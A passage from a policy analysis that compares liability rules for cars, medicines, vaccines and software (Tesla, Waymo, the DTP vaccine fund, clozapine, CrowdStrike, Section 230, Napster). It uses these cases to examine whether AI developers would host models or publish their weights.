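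In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, leaving it liable for $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025). The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek). Tesla has settled other claims, including a lawsuit over a death involving Autopilot (Carscoops, 2026).

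The plaintiffs said the car should have had three more features: a block on using Autopilot where it wasn't designed to work, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) replies that these features were not standard in 2019. It argues that carmakers will add fewer safety features if adding one makes them liable for leaving out others. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that McGee might have been distracted by his phone in a car without Autopilot.

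The Chamber represents businesses that would like less liability, but its concern is reasonable. A simpler car would have produced no record of 23 strikeouts for the plaintiffs to use. But two of the three missing features would have given Tesla more control over how people used Autopilot. A carmaker can therefore reduce its exposure either by removing technology or by adding such controls and continuing to sell driver assistance.

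Tesla remained liable after selling the car, whereas a New York leasing company would have ended its liability by selling it. A manufacturer is liable for a defective design no matter who owns the car, so a rule based on design gives a carmaker much less reason to prefer selling cars to operating them.

### Three ways to provide automated driving

Mercedes sells a system, Drive Pilot, that regulators have certified to drive without the driver watching the road. In Germany it works on motorways at up to 95 kilometres per hour. The driver can watch a film on the car's screen but must take over when the system signals. Mercedes has said it will accept responsibility if the system causes a crash while the driver is meeting this obligation. A driver who ignores a signal to take over may therefore still be liable.

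Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs a taxi service with driverless cars. It maintains the cars, decides where they can go and employs remote staff who can respond to a car's requests for guidance in confusing situations. An injured cyclist has no driver to sue, but can sue Waymo as both the operator of the car and the developer of its driving system. California also requires companies with driverless permits to show that they can pay at least $5 million in damages.

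| | Tesla on Autopilot | Mercedes on Drive Pilot | Waymo robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road | The driver | The system, until it asks the driver to take over | The system |
| Who pays an injured stranger | The driver's insurer, and Tesla if its design was defective | In Germany, usually the insurer of the person who keeps the car, which may recover from Mercedes for a defect | Usually Waymo or its insurer |
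| What the company can monitor | Use of Autopilot and warnings to the driver | When the system was on and when it asked the driver to take over | Every journey |
| What the company can correct | The software, though the owner controls some settings | The software and the conditions for using it, but not the owner's upkeep | The software, the upkeep, the service area and whether a car goes out at all |

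Regular updates give carmakers considerable control over cars they have sold. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers through an over-the-air update. The federal safety regulator opened an investigation into the remedy the following April, partly because some of it was opt-in and easy for owners to reverse.

Waymo can change its cars' software without an owner's agreement, but control over a fleet doesn't guarantee a quick fix. In late 2025, Waymo changed its software after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The city's school district said more violations followed the change, and Waymo then issued a formal recall.

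A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars had generated nine property damage claims and two injury claims in 25.3 million miles, when human drivers would have been expected to generate 78 and 26. A company that runs its own fleet can easily count both the miles and the claims, as Waymo did, which helps an insurer set a price. The study doesn't show that keeping ownership of the cars made them safer, because the same software might have done as well in cars that Waymo sold.

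### Rules that assign responsibility

Under a 2018 British act, if an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer first pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. If the owner altered the software or ignored a safety-critical update, the insurer can seek the money from the owner, but it must still pay any injured third party.

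The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires each self-driving vehicle to have a company that is responsible for how it behaves. This company, the "authorised self-driving entity", must be in good financial standing, and the regulator can fine it or suspend its authorisation. A person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If a journey has no such person, a licensed operator oversees it. The government has planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

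German law makes a vehicle's keeper strictly liable and requires them to have insurance. The keeper is the person who uses the vehicle for their own purposes and has practical control over it. In a long lease, this is usually the customer, regardless of who holds the title, so a German leasing company would have had little reason to copy the New York balloon loans.

A 2021 German law extended this system to vehicles without a driver. They can operate only in approved areas, and the keeper must arrange for a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely or approve a manoeuvre. The keeper's liability for injuries in a crash is capped at €10 million when the car drives itself, twice the usual limit. A company that runs its own robotaxis is their keeper, but the buyer takes on that role if the company sells them. This gives the company some reason to sell, although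 it would still face product liability for defects.

The American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin would remove that difference. In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), they propose that manufacturers of highly automated vehicles pay for all injuries arising from the vehicles' operation, through a fund that would replace ordinary lawsuits. Victims wouldn't have to prove a defect in the software. The scheme would begin once these vehicles made up a quarter of those on the road, when Abraham and Rabin expect arguments about driver error to matter much less.

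This is a form of enterprise liability, and it would treat a sold car and a robotaxi alike. Selling the car wouldn't reduce the manufacturer's payments, but the manufacturer would then depend on the buyer to clean the sensors and install updates. If it expected buyers to do this badly, it might keep the cars and run them itself. Manufacturer liability can therefore encourage a company to keep control of its cars, whereas New York's lessors were encouraged to give up control because liability there followed title.

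### Other reasons to run robotaxis as a service

Other explanations account for Waymo's decision to run a taxi service at least as well as the idea that it expects to be liable for its cars anyway.

Sensors and computers are expensive, and a taxi uses them for more of the day than a private car does. If the equipment adds $40,000 to a car and lasts five years, a private owner who drives an hour a day pays about $22 for it per hour of use, while a taxi company that runs the car 12 hours a day pays less than $2. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class in early 2026, reportedly because the system was costly and demand was modest.

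Technical limits also favour running a robotaxi service over selling self-driving cars. Waymo can open in one city, learn its roads and avoid bad weather, but someone who buys a car expects it to work wherever they drive. The need for detailed maps is a weaker reason to offer a service, because a manufacturer could send them to private cars too. Mercedes has shown that a company can sell a system that works only on certain roads, although customers may not pay much for it.

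Permits don't require the taxi model either. California has given Mercedes a permit for automated driving in cars it sells. But a regulator can deal more easily with one operator than with thousands of owners. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise soon took all its driverless cars off American roads.

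General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and turned to automated driving for private cars. Waymo and Toyota have also discussed technology for private cars. Both developments are consistent with companies choosing between taxis and private cars based on cost and technical progress. Liability probably affects how cautiously these companies expand, but there is little evidence that it made them choose taxis.

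### Cars and AI weights

The leasing case is good evidence that large companies will change the legal form of their business to avoid liability. It is weaker evidence of how much control AI developers would give up, because leasing companies had almost no control over their customers' driving. They gave up title to their vehicles but kept most of their business. A developer that publishes weights gives up control of the model, which may be worth far more to it than title was to the leasing companies.

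Harm done by a car is also easy to trace, because the car has a number plate and a registered keeper and is usually still at the scene after a crash. In most places the keeper must have insurance. When New York's lessors transferred title to their customers, victims could no longer sue the richest defendant, but they could usually still identify the driver and claim on an insurance policy. The accounting firm in the Firefox example might have nobody to claim from if the thief used downloaded weights.

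A buyer also cannot copy a car. If Tesla sells one Model S, only one driver at a time can misuse it, and Tesla can send a correction to that car. Many people can misuse published weights at once, and the developer cannot send corrections to their copies. A privately owned Tesla that still reports to the company and receives updates is closer to a hosted model than to released weights.

Openpilot, driver-assistance software from the start-up Comma.ai, is a better match for released weights. In 2016, the company planned to sell a $999 device that would add automated steering and braking to ordinary cars. The federal safety regulator asked for evidence that the device was safe and threatened daily fines if the company didn't answer. The founder, George Hotz, cancelled the device, saying he would rather build technology than deal with regulators and lawyers. About a month later, the company released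 the software as a free download.

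## Medicines: withdrawal, monitored supply and compensation funds

A drug maker facing lawsuits can stop selling the drug, raise the price, or keep control over who takes it and how. Comma.ai could cancel its device and still give people the software, but a drug maker has no similar option, because publishing a formula doesn't supply anyone with pills.

### The whooping cough vaccine

DTP is a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. In 1982 an American television documentary blamed it for brain damage in children. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*, claimants filed nine product liability suits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three domestic makers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales.

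Later research traced many of the illnesses to a genetic form of epilepsy. But the cases were expensive to defend, and a maker could lose even when it sold what health officials recommended. Regulation's *Vaccines and Product Liability* (1985) describes two 1984 verdicts based on the theory that American vaccine policy should have been different.

Lederle charged $11.40 a dose in 1986, then cut the price four times, to $5.41. A company executive attributed the cuts to fewer lawsuits and a new federal compensation fund, according to the Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter. Buyers also had to pay a tax of $4.56 a dose to support the fund. The tax offset most of the cuts, so the total was only 13% lower than in 1986.

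The higher price in effect included insurance, since it paid for the right to sue. Manning (1996), in *Is the Insurance Aspect of Producer Liability Valued by Consumers?*, concluded that this insurance left buyers worse off than they would have been without producer liability. Manning estimated that by 1985, about a million fewer children had been properly immunised with the DTP and polio vaccines because of the change in liability. Unvaccinated children can infect others, so some of the loss fell on people outside those families. Vaccine makers are not paid for protecting these people, so that protection is an externalised benefit, like those of a released model.

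Liability was probably the main cause of the DTP crisis, because the suits, exits and price rises came so close together and the price fell once the suits declined. Liability is a weaker explanation for why so few companies make vaccines of any kind. Danzon and Pereira found that high fixed costs and competition on price and quality contributed to exits from American vaccine markets. Wyeth, which had taken over Lederle, gave up tetanus vaccines in 2001, more than a decade after Congress shielded it from most lawsuits.

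An AI developer that fears lawsuits over released weights can stop releasing them and still sell hosted access, which is an easier option than the vaccine makers had. The public then loses only the benefits that depend on having the weights, such as private use in a hospital. A developer that can't host its model profitably may withdraw it altogether.

### A fund instead of lawsuits

Congress responded to the crisis with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) explains how the Act's fund works. An injured person files a claim in federal court against the health secretary, not the manufacturer. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon the first symptoms must appear. If the injury matches the table, the court usually presumes the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the claimant has to prove causation. The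 claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness in either case. The fund usually pays the claimant's lawyers even if the claim fails.

By the end of the 2025 fiscal year, the program had decided 25,026 claims and found 48% of them eligible for compensation. It had paid out $4.89 billion and still held $4.66 billion. Between 2006 and 2024, about 1.9 claims succeeded for every million doses distributed.

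Congress originally set the tax according to risk. The tax was $4.56 on a DTP dose and six cents on a dose without the whooping cough component. Since 1997 the rate has been 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents, which is simpler but no longer rewards a safer product.

The way an AI fund set its charges would affect whether a developer hosted a model or released it. Suppose the fund replaced lawsuits and charged the hypothetical developer for expected harm, 20 for hosting and 60 for release. Hosting would then be worth 60 and release 30, so the developer would host, even if nobody could trace the harm. If the fund instead charged a flat 40 for either form, hosting would be worth 40 and release 50, so the developer would release the weights.

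A fund can also protect companies without doing much for victims. A separate federal program covers vaccines used in declared emergencies, including those for COVID-19. Taxpayers finance it, claimants face a higher standard of proof, and most of them can't sue afterwards. By March 2026, it had decided 6,827 claims over COVID-19 vaccines and found 95 eligible, or about 1.4%, according to KFF.

### *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*

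Hannah Bruesewitz had seizures after a DTP injection in 1992, when she was six months old. The compensation program rejected her claim, so her parents sued the manufacturer. The 1986 Act bars claims over side effects that were "unavoidable" in a properly made vaccine with proper warnings. Her parents argued that the company should have sold a vaccine with a safer design, which would have avoided her seizures.

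In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to two. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* (2011) quotes the holding that the Act "preempts all design-defect claims" for injuries from vaccine side effects. Families can still sue over a contaminated batch or a bad warning, but they generally have to go through the compensation program first.

Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that nobody would then make manufacturers keep their designs up to date. The history of the whooping cough vaccine partly supports her. Japan switched to a version with fewer side effects in 1981, but American regulators didn't license one for babies until 1996. But that was eight years after the shield took effect, so manufacturers did improve the vaccine without the threat of design claims.

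### Who controls the shield

The maker's protection covers only vaccines on the official table, and the table has become a political issue. In January 2026, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ended its recommendation that all children receive six vaccines, including the seasonal flu vaccine. A federal judge suspended the new schedule in March, and the government appealed. In October, an appeals court was still considering a related order that blocks Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s appointments to the panel that advises the CDC on vaccines (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*).

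If the schedule took effect, Kennedy might try to remove the flu vaccine from the table. The Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026) explains that injured people could then sue the manufacturer directly, though it might still have to pay the tax. It is unclear whether Kennedy has the power to remove a vaccine. Bloomberg Government's *New US Vaccine Guidance for Kids Raises Risk for Injury Program* quotes a lawyer for vaccine claimants who says the protections "do not disappear automatically or by tweet", because changing the table requires a formal rule.

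Other proposals would expand what the fund covers. Kennedy has received a petition to add hundreds of injuries to the table, and he wants to include autism, although no credible evidence links it to vaccination. KFF reports concerns that adding such a common condition could bankrupt the program. In January the health department dismissed half the members of the commission that reviews changes to the table, according to The Regulatory Review's *Stress-Testing Proposals to Add Autism to the VICP* (2026).

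A vaccine maker that loses its protection from liability can stop selling the vaccine, but a developer that published weights under similar protection could not withdraw the copies if a later government removed that protection. The protection would therefore do less to encourage release unless the law guaranteed it for models already published.

### Clozapine: no blood, no drug

Clozapine helps some people with schizophrenia when other medicines have failed. It can also destroy so many white blood cells that an ordinary infection becomes fatal. After a cluster of deaths in Finland in 1975, its Swiss maker, Sandoz, withdrew it from several countries. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1989 but required weekly blood tests.

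When sales began in February 1990, Sandoz sold the drug in the United States only as part of its own monitoring system. Each week, a nurse or technician from a company called Caremark took the patient's blood, and a Roche laboratory tested it. Caremark handed over the next week's pills only if the result was safe.

Sandoz defended the system as a way to ensure that nobody took the drug without a test. A missed test could kill a patient and bring a lawsuit, so liability also gave the company a reason for this control. But Sandoz also made its customers pay for the testing. The package cost $172 a week, or about $9,000 a year. According to the Pink Sheet, state governments in an antitrust suit cited a Sandoz document that put the drug's own cost at $500 a year per patient. That figure may leave out research costs, and Sandoz refused to discuss the drug's price separately.

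The states accused Sandoz of illegal tying, which means refusing to sell one product unless the customer also buys another. They argued that this raised prices and kept other providers from doing the blood tests. The FDA also undermined the company's position. In July 1990, it told Sandoz to remove the name of its monitoring system from the drug's label and describe what any acceptable system would need, according to Citeline's *Sandoz' CPMS Patient Management System Must Be Deleted from Clozaril Label*.

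Sandoz opened up distribution in May 1991. An agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, then barred it from making clozapine buyers purchase other goods or services from Sandoz or a company it chose. In 1992, Sandoz and Caremark settled with the states for $20 million. The terms reported in Citeline's *Sandoz and Caremark Settle Clozaril Antitrust Case with $20 Mil. Fund* gave purchasers back $38 of each $172 weekly payment, or about 22%.

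Blood testing remained compulsory after the tie ended, but hospitals and pharmacies could arrange it themselves. Sandoz kept a national register of results. In 1998, company researchers reported that of the 99,502 Americans who had taken the drug between 1990 and 1994, 382 developed the blood disorder and 12 died of it. Based on rates before the launch, they would have expected up to 995 cases and 149 deaths. The earlier rates were uncertain, and the researchers had an interest in the result. But most of the five years came after Sandoz had given up its monopoly on testing, so monitoring evidently didn't depend on a single seller.

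Access also improved. About 10,000 patients used clozapine during the 16 months of tied sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Maker Sets Up Suit Settlement Fund* (1992). By 1994 the number had risen to nearly 100,000, but use of a new drug usually grows anyway, so the rise doesn't show how much difference ending the tie made.

Tied clozapine was much like a hosted AI model, because the customer received a little at a time and the company could refuse the next delivery. Regulators kept the safety check but ended the company's exclusive control of it. An AI developer could do something similar by licensing several cloud companies to run its model with the same logging and screening. Customers could then choose between hosts without anyone publishing the weights. A public download is more like giving a patient a lifetime's supply of pills on the first visit, because nobody can then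 require a test before the next dose.

### Why the clozapine programme ended

In 2015 the FDA merged manufacturers' separate clozapine registers into one programme. Doctors, pharmacies and patients had to enrol, and a pharmacist needed a recent blood result on record before supplying the drug. In November 2024 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 to end the programme, according to Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025), and it ended on 13 June 2025.

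The danger to patients remained, and the FDA (2025) still recommends regular blood tests, especially in the first months of treatment. But it concluded from 20 years of data that doctors understood the risk much better than in 1989, and that a warning on the label was enough. Patients and carers had also told its advisers that the paperwork could keep people from getting the drug. There isn't yet a long record of what happens without the programme, but the FDA could bring it back if deaths rose.

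### Thalidomide and isotretinoin

Around 1960, thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide. In 1998 the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that its maker, Celgene, controlled every prescription. Doctors, pharmacies and patients had to register. Women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests and use two forms of contraception, and a pharmacist could supply no more than 28 days of capsules at a time. Without these controls, the drug would probably not have been on sale. About 124,000 patients registered in the programme's early years, including roughly 6,000 women who could become pregnant, and its records contained only a handful of confirmed pregnancies.

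Isotretinoin, an acne drug that also causes birth defects, has been harder to control. Since 2006, the iPLEDGE programme has required registration, monthly pregnancy tests and a short deadline for collecting each month's supply. In a study of patients in northern California, fetal exposures fell from 3.11 per 1,000 courses of treatment under the previous programme to 2.67 under iPLEDGE, a difference that could be due to chance. Reports of pregnancies to the FDA fell from 768 in 2006 to between 218 and 310 a year after 2011, but doctors and patients don't report every pregnancy.

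Doctors soon began to prescribe thalidomide for cancer, and most of its patients were older people with the disease, while many isotretinoin patients are young women. Registration lets a company know who has the drug but doesn't control what patients do at home, and some people get isotretinoin from foreign websites without any checks. People can likewise avoid identity checks on a hosted AI model if a similar model is available to download.

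The programmes also burden careful patients. When iPLEDGE moved to a new website in December 2021, many patients and doctors couldn't log in and some treatments stopped. In 2023 the FDA told manufacturers to loosen the rules, for example by letting doctors accept home pregnancy tests and ending a 19-day wait for women who missed their first collection deadline.

Restricting a drug's supply can protect its maker from competitors as well as protect patients. Makers of generic drugs accused Celgene of using its safety programme as an excuse to refuse them the thalidomide samples they needed for testing. In 2019, Congress gave generic makers a right to sue for samples. An AI company that says it keeps its weights private for safety may also be protecting its revenue, so its decision to offer only a hosted service is poor evidence of how much it fears lawsuits.

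### Warning the prescriber

A drug maker normally fulfils its duty to warn by telling the doctor about a drug's risks, even if the doctor never tells the patient. American lawyers call this the learned intermediary rule. The doctor knows the patient's history, can compare treatments and decides whether the patient gets the drug. If the maker warned the doctor properly and the doctor ignored the warning, the patient's claim is usually against the doctor.

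An AI developer might want the same protection when it supplies a model to a deployer. A hospital that tests a model, limits it to certain tasks and has doctors check its answers comes fairly close to the role of a prescriber, so the developer could reasonably expect it to pass on warnings. A start-up that puts the same model into a companionship app does not come close to that role, because it has no professional training, knows little about its users and earns more when they talk to the app for longer.

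Courts have refused to apply the rule when nobody exercises that kind of judgment. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man became paralysed after taking a polio vaccine at a mass clinic. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturer had to make sure warnings reached the people taking it, because no doctor was weighing the risk for each of them. In 1999, New Jersey's highest court made another exception for drugs that companies advertise directly to patients. A chat app that a developer markets to the public looks more like these cases than a prescription.

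A public download has no equivalent of a prescriber. Users can download the file without telling the website that stores it what they want it for, and a cloud company that rents out chips may not know which model is running. The accounting firm needed someone who could refuse the thief. Structured access can provide such a person, as when Anthropic chose which defenders could use Claude Mythos Preview, but the rule about warnings doesn't do so by itself.

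### Differences between drugs and AI models

A new drug has to pass clinical trials before a company can sell it. Philipson, Sun and Goldman argue that if the FDA already demands more safety work than liability would, lawsuits raise prices without making drugs safer. This is a good argument for limiting vaccine makers' liability, but it is harder to apply to AI because no American regulator has to approve a model before its developer offers it to the public. A liability shield like the one in *Bruesewitz* would therefore remove one of the few existing pressures on a developer to test its models.

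Drug injuries are also easier to list in a table than harms from AI. The vaccine fund can list an illness and the hours or days after vaccination in which it must begin, because each vaccine stays the same and doctors have seen its effects in many people. A general-purpose model can contribute to harms as different as a theft and a wrong diagnosis, and anyone with the weights can change what it does.

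The maker of a medicine is also normally known, because packages carry a name and a batch number and only a company with a factory can produce the drug in quantity. The DES cases were an exception. An attack with a downloaded model, by contrast, may leave no record of who made the model.

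## Software and online services: disclaimers, immunity and redesign

Software makers have rarely had to pay for defects in their programs, even when it was clear whose program had failed. M.A. Mortenson, an American building contractor, calculated its bid for a hospital project with a program from Timberline Software, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug, but in *M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corp.* (2000) the Washington Supreme Court upheld a licence term that limited any claim to the price of the program.

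Most software licences provide the program "as is", which removes the promise, otherwise implied in a sale, that goods are fit for ordinary use. They also cap damages and exclude indirect losses, such as the profits a business loses while its computers are down. Dean Ball points out in Hyperdimensional that courts rejected such disclaimers for physical products in the last century but still enforce them for software.

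A licence doesn't bind someone who never accepted it. But bugs usually cost people money rather than injure them, and American tort law seldom covers purely financial loss. Without this bar, known as the economic loss rule, one failed program could lead to claims from every business that lost a sale. Ball adds that lawyers have struggled to say how careful a reasonable programmer should be, and courts still disagree about whether code is a product.

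The accounting firm would face most of these obstacles if it sued Mozilla over the flaw in Firefox. Mozilla supplies the browser free and "as is", and the firm's loss was financial.

### CrowdStrike and Delta

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs on customers' computers and receives frequent updates. On 19 July 2024, one update made the program look for a 21st piece of data when it had only 20, and about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't receive the fix, so people had to repair them by hand.

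Gizmodo reports an estimated cost of $5.4 billion to Fortune 500 companies. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and puts its loss at $550 million. It sued CrowdStrike that October. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, Delta says CrowdStrike sent the update to every customer at once with almost no testing, and installed it without Delta's consent.

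CrowdStrike asked the court to dismiss the case, citing the damages cap in its contract and Georgia's economic loss rule, NBC Philadelphia reported. The company expects the cap to limit any award to less than $10 million, under 2% of Delta's claimed loss.

In May 2025, the judge let Delta try to prove gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Gross negligence is a failure to take even slight care, and Georgia courts generally don't let a contract excuse it. Delta alleges that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error. The judge also allowed a claim for computer trespass. But Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that she dismissed the product liability claim, and says the ruling suggests that the cap will apply to any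 damages Delta wins.

Both surviving claims depend on CrowdStrike's power to change software on its customers' machines. Its update crashed 8.5 million of them in little more than an hour. A company that sold the program on a disc and never updated it could not have crashed so many machines so quickly, and it could not face a trespass claim over an update.

The parties to the case were still exchanging evidence when CrowdStrike (2026) published its report for the quarter ending in April. The company described its settlement offers to other customers as immaterial and said insurance would cover them. Its revenue was 26% higher than a year earlier.

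Stranded passengers also sued CrowdStrike, but they lost on grounds that had little to do with software. The federal law that deregulated airlines blocks such claims, just as it would block them against the airlines, according to Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025). An appeals court agreed in May 2026.

Customers and their insurers have therefore borne much of the cost so far. United Airlines says seven of its insurers paid their shares of its claim for the CrowdStrike outage, and it is suing another for $5 million (Insurance Business, *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim*, 2026). The contractual barriers to liability have held up well even though the loss was huge and its cause was obvious, but a verdict of gross negligence could still overcome them.

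### From sold copies to hosted software

From about 2000, many software companies stopped selling copies of their programs and began charging subscriptions for programs they ran on their own servers. This gave them steady revenue, less piracy and a single version to maintain, and their customers no longer needed their own servers.

Software liability changed less than the technology did. Hosting contracts still disclaim most losses, often cap damages at about a year's fees and compensate customers for outages with a credit on the next bill. The main new legal risk came from holding customers' data. From 2003, California required companies to tell people when their personal information was stolen, and other states followed. Those notices gave victims and their lawyers the facts they needed to sue.

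Software companies moved from selling discs to hosting even though liability gave them some reason not to. They probably did so because the commercial gains were large and their contracts kept the extra legal cost small.

A different legal rule did give companies a reason to host software. Under the General Public License, a common open-source licence, a company that distributes an altered program must also share its source code, but one that only runs the program on its own servers can keep its changes private because it isn't distributing the program.

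### Proposals to make software companies pay

In March 2023, the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed shifting liability onto companies that sell insecure software. It called for a law that would stop powerful vendors from disclaiming all liability by contract and would set a standard of care. A safe harbour would protect companies from liability if they followed recognised secure development practices.

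The White House consulted legal scholars, but the administration left office in January 2025 without getting such a law through Congress. That June, President Trump cancelled a plan to make the government's software suppliers submit proof of their security practices. Ball, who opposes liability for traditional software, notes that similar bills have mostly faltered in the United States.

The design of a safe harbour matters as much as whether there is one. In 2024 the lawyer James Dempsey proposed that vendors should always be liable for certain well-known mistakes, such as building the same password into every copy, and that a good development process should protect them only against claims over subtler flaws. Ball has suggested two versions for AI. In one, developers accept a central regulator in return for a shield from liability or firm limits on it. In the other, an industry body sets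 best practices, and companies can choose to follow them and gain protection, or not follow them and rely on insurance. He warns that courts tend to weaken such protections over time.

A safe harbour with many conditions that apply after launch, such as releasing updates in stages or correcting flaws within a week, would favour hosting, because a host can meet them and a developer that has published weights usually can't. A safe harbour based only on testing before launch would treat hosted and downloadable models alike.

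The EU has gone further, but through regulation rather than a new right to sue. Under its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, manufacturers must build security into digital products and normally provide security updates for at least five years. Regulators can fine them up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most of these duties apply from December 2027. The Act covers downloadable software and the online services a product needs to work, but software offered purely as an online service mostly falls under other EU rules.

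The EU's Cyber Resilience Act treats open-source software more leniently. Someone who contributes code to a project that other people run has no duties under the Act. An organisation, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use is a "steward". It must have a security policy, cooperate with regulators and report flaws that attackers are exploiting, but regulators can't fine it. A manufacturer that builds the same software into a product has the full set of duties, which include checking the components it uses and reporting any flaws it finds in them to their maintainers. The EU's product liability directive also exempts non-commercial open-source software.

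Log4j, a free tool for recording what a program does, illustrates the case for sparing unpaid contributors from liability. Volunteers maintained it, and large companies had built it into their products without paying. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a flaw that let attackers take over machines running it. If the volunteers had been liable for every resulting loss, their safest course would have been to stop publishing code. A commercial user knows how it will use the tool and can test it, repair the code, insure against failure and pass the cost to customers. The 2023 strategy made the same distinction and would have spared the open-source developer of a component used in a commercial product.

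That argument is weaker for AI models. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, explain that outsiders can find the faulty line in an open-source program and send the maintainers a correction. They can't do this with weights. A business that discovers a serious flaw in an open-weight model can fine-tune the model or add a filter, but without the training data it may have to ask the original developer for a proper fix. Commercial users are therefore less able to meet the whole duty themselves, and the original developer is more often a large company than a volunteer.

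### Moderation and Section 230

Early online services' exposure to claims depended heavily on how much control they exercised. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a newsletter available through CompuServe had allegedly defamed a competitor. Another company managed the forum that carried the newsletter, and CompuServe did not review the newsletter before it appeared. A federal court treated CompuServe like a bookshop, which is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that it is distributing a defamatory statement.

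Prodigy did more to control its service. It screened messages for offensive words, published rules of conduct and appointed people who could delete posts. When an anonymous user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, the firm sued Prodigy. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court treated Prodigy as a publisher, like a newspaper, because it had chosen to exercise editorial control. A service could therefore reduce its risk of liability by leaving all posts up.

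Congress removed this penalty within nine months. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts can't treat an online service as the publisher of what its users write. The section also protects services that remove material in good faith. The two rulings show that a liability rule can penalize a service for exercising control, but Congress acted too quickly for anyone to see whether services would have stopped moderating.

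With Section 230, Congress made it legally safe for online services to control what users post, but it did so by removing most of their liability for those posts, even when a service knows a post is harmful and leaves it up. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a man received threats after somebody posted fake advertisements with his phone number. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected America Online even though he had told the company about the posts.

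Section 230 gives online services immunity only for content that other people provide. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons died in a high-speed crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. An appeals court let the suit proceed because Snap had designed the filter itself. A chatbot developer has a similar problem, since its own model generates the answers. A website that stores weights uploaded by users might have a better claim to immunity.

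### Napster and its successors

File sharing is the clearest case of companies redesigning a product to give up control. Napster, which appeared in June 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers. The songs stayed on users' hard drives, but Napster's servers kept an index of who had which song. Record companies sued Napster that December.

Napster compared itself to Sony, whose video recorders people also used to copy protected works. In 1984, the Supreme Court had refused to hold Sony liable merely for selling a machine with substantial lawful uses. The comparison failed, according to the law professor Tim Wu in *When Code Isn't Law* (2003), because the court found that Napster could block users who shared protected songs, whereas Sony had no power over a recorder it had sold. The record companies notified Napster of thousands of infringing files, then showed that the files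 were still available.

Programmers responded to the legal action against Napster by decentralizing file sharing. Gnutella, released in 2000, had no central index. Each computer passed search requests to others, so no company could monitor the network or switch it off. Gene Kan, one of its developers, wrote that Napster had seemed a good idea a year earlier, but that the record industry's legal action now made Gnutella look much better.

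| Network | What its company controlled | Result in court | Weakness of the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napster | The index and users' access | Lost | Easy to sue |
| Early Gnutella | Nothing once people had the software | No lawsuit by 2003 | Crashes and selfish users |
| FastTrack, used by KaZaA and Grokster | Registration and log-in, but not searches or copying | Grokster won in two lower courts, then lost in the Supreme Court | Relied on the fastest users' computers to do extra work |

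Decentralised networks also have technical advantages, since nobody has to pay for large servers, but early Gnutella worked worse than Napster. It crashed in July 2000 and was unusable for more than a month, and almost 70% of its users shared no files. Wu argues that programmers had to give up the best design for speed and ease of use to avoid liability. Their willingness to accept a worse product is good evidence that the law influenced them. FastTrack's designers later restored a little central control to make their network run better, while trying to keep too little control for a court to hold them liable.

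Wu compares such a programmer to a tax lawyer who looks for gaps between a law's purpose and its practical limits. He doubts the method would work against many other laws, because copyright had two unusual weaknesses. Its enforcement relied on suing a few large distributors rather than millions of listeners, and many people saw nothing wrong with private copying. In a 1989 survey he cites, 63% of people thought it acceptable to tape music for a friend.

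Released weights create an enforcement problem similar to that of file sharing, but public attitudes are different, since few people approve of emptying client accounts. This disapproval gives only partial protection, because one thief with a capable model can cause a large loss without the millions of participants it took for file sharing to hurt record companies.

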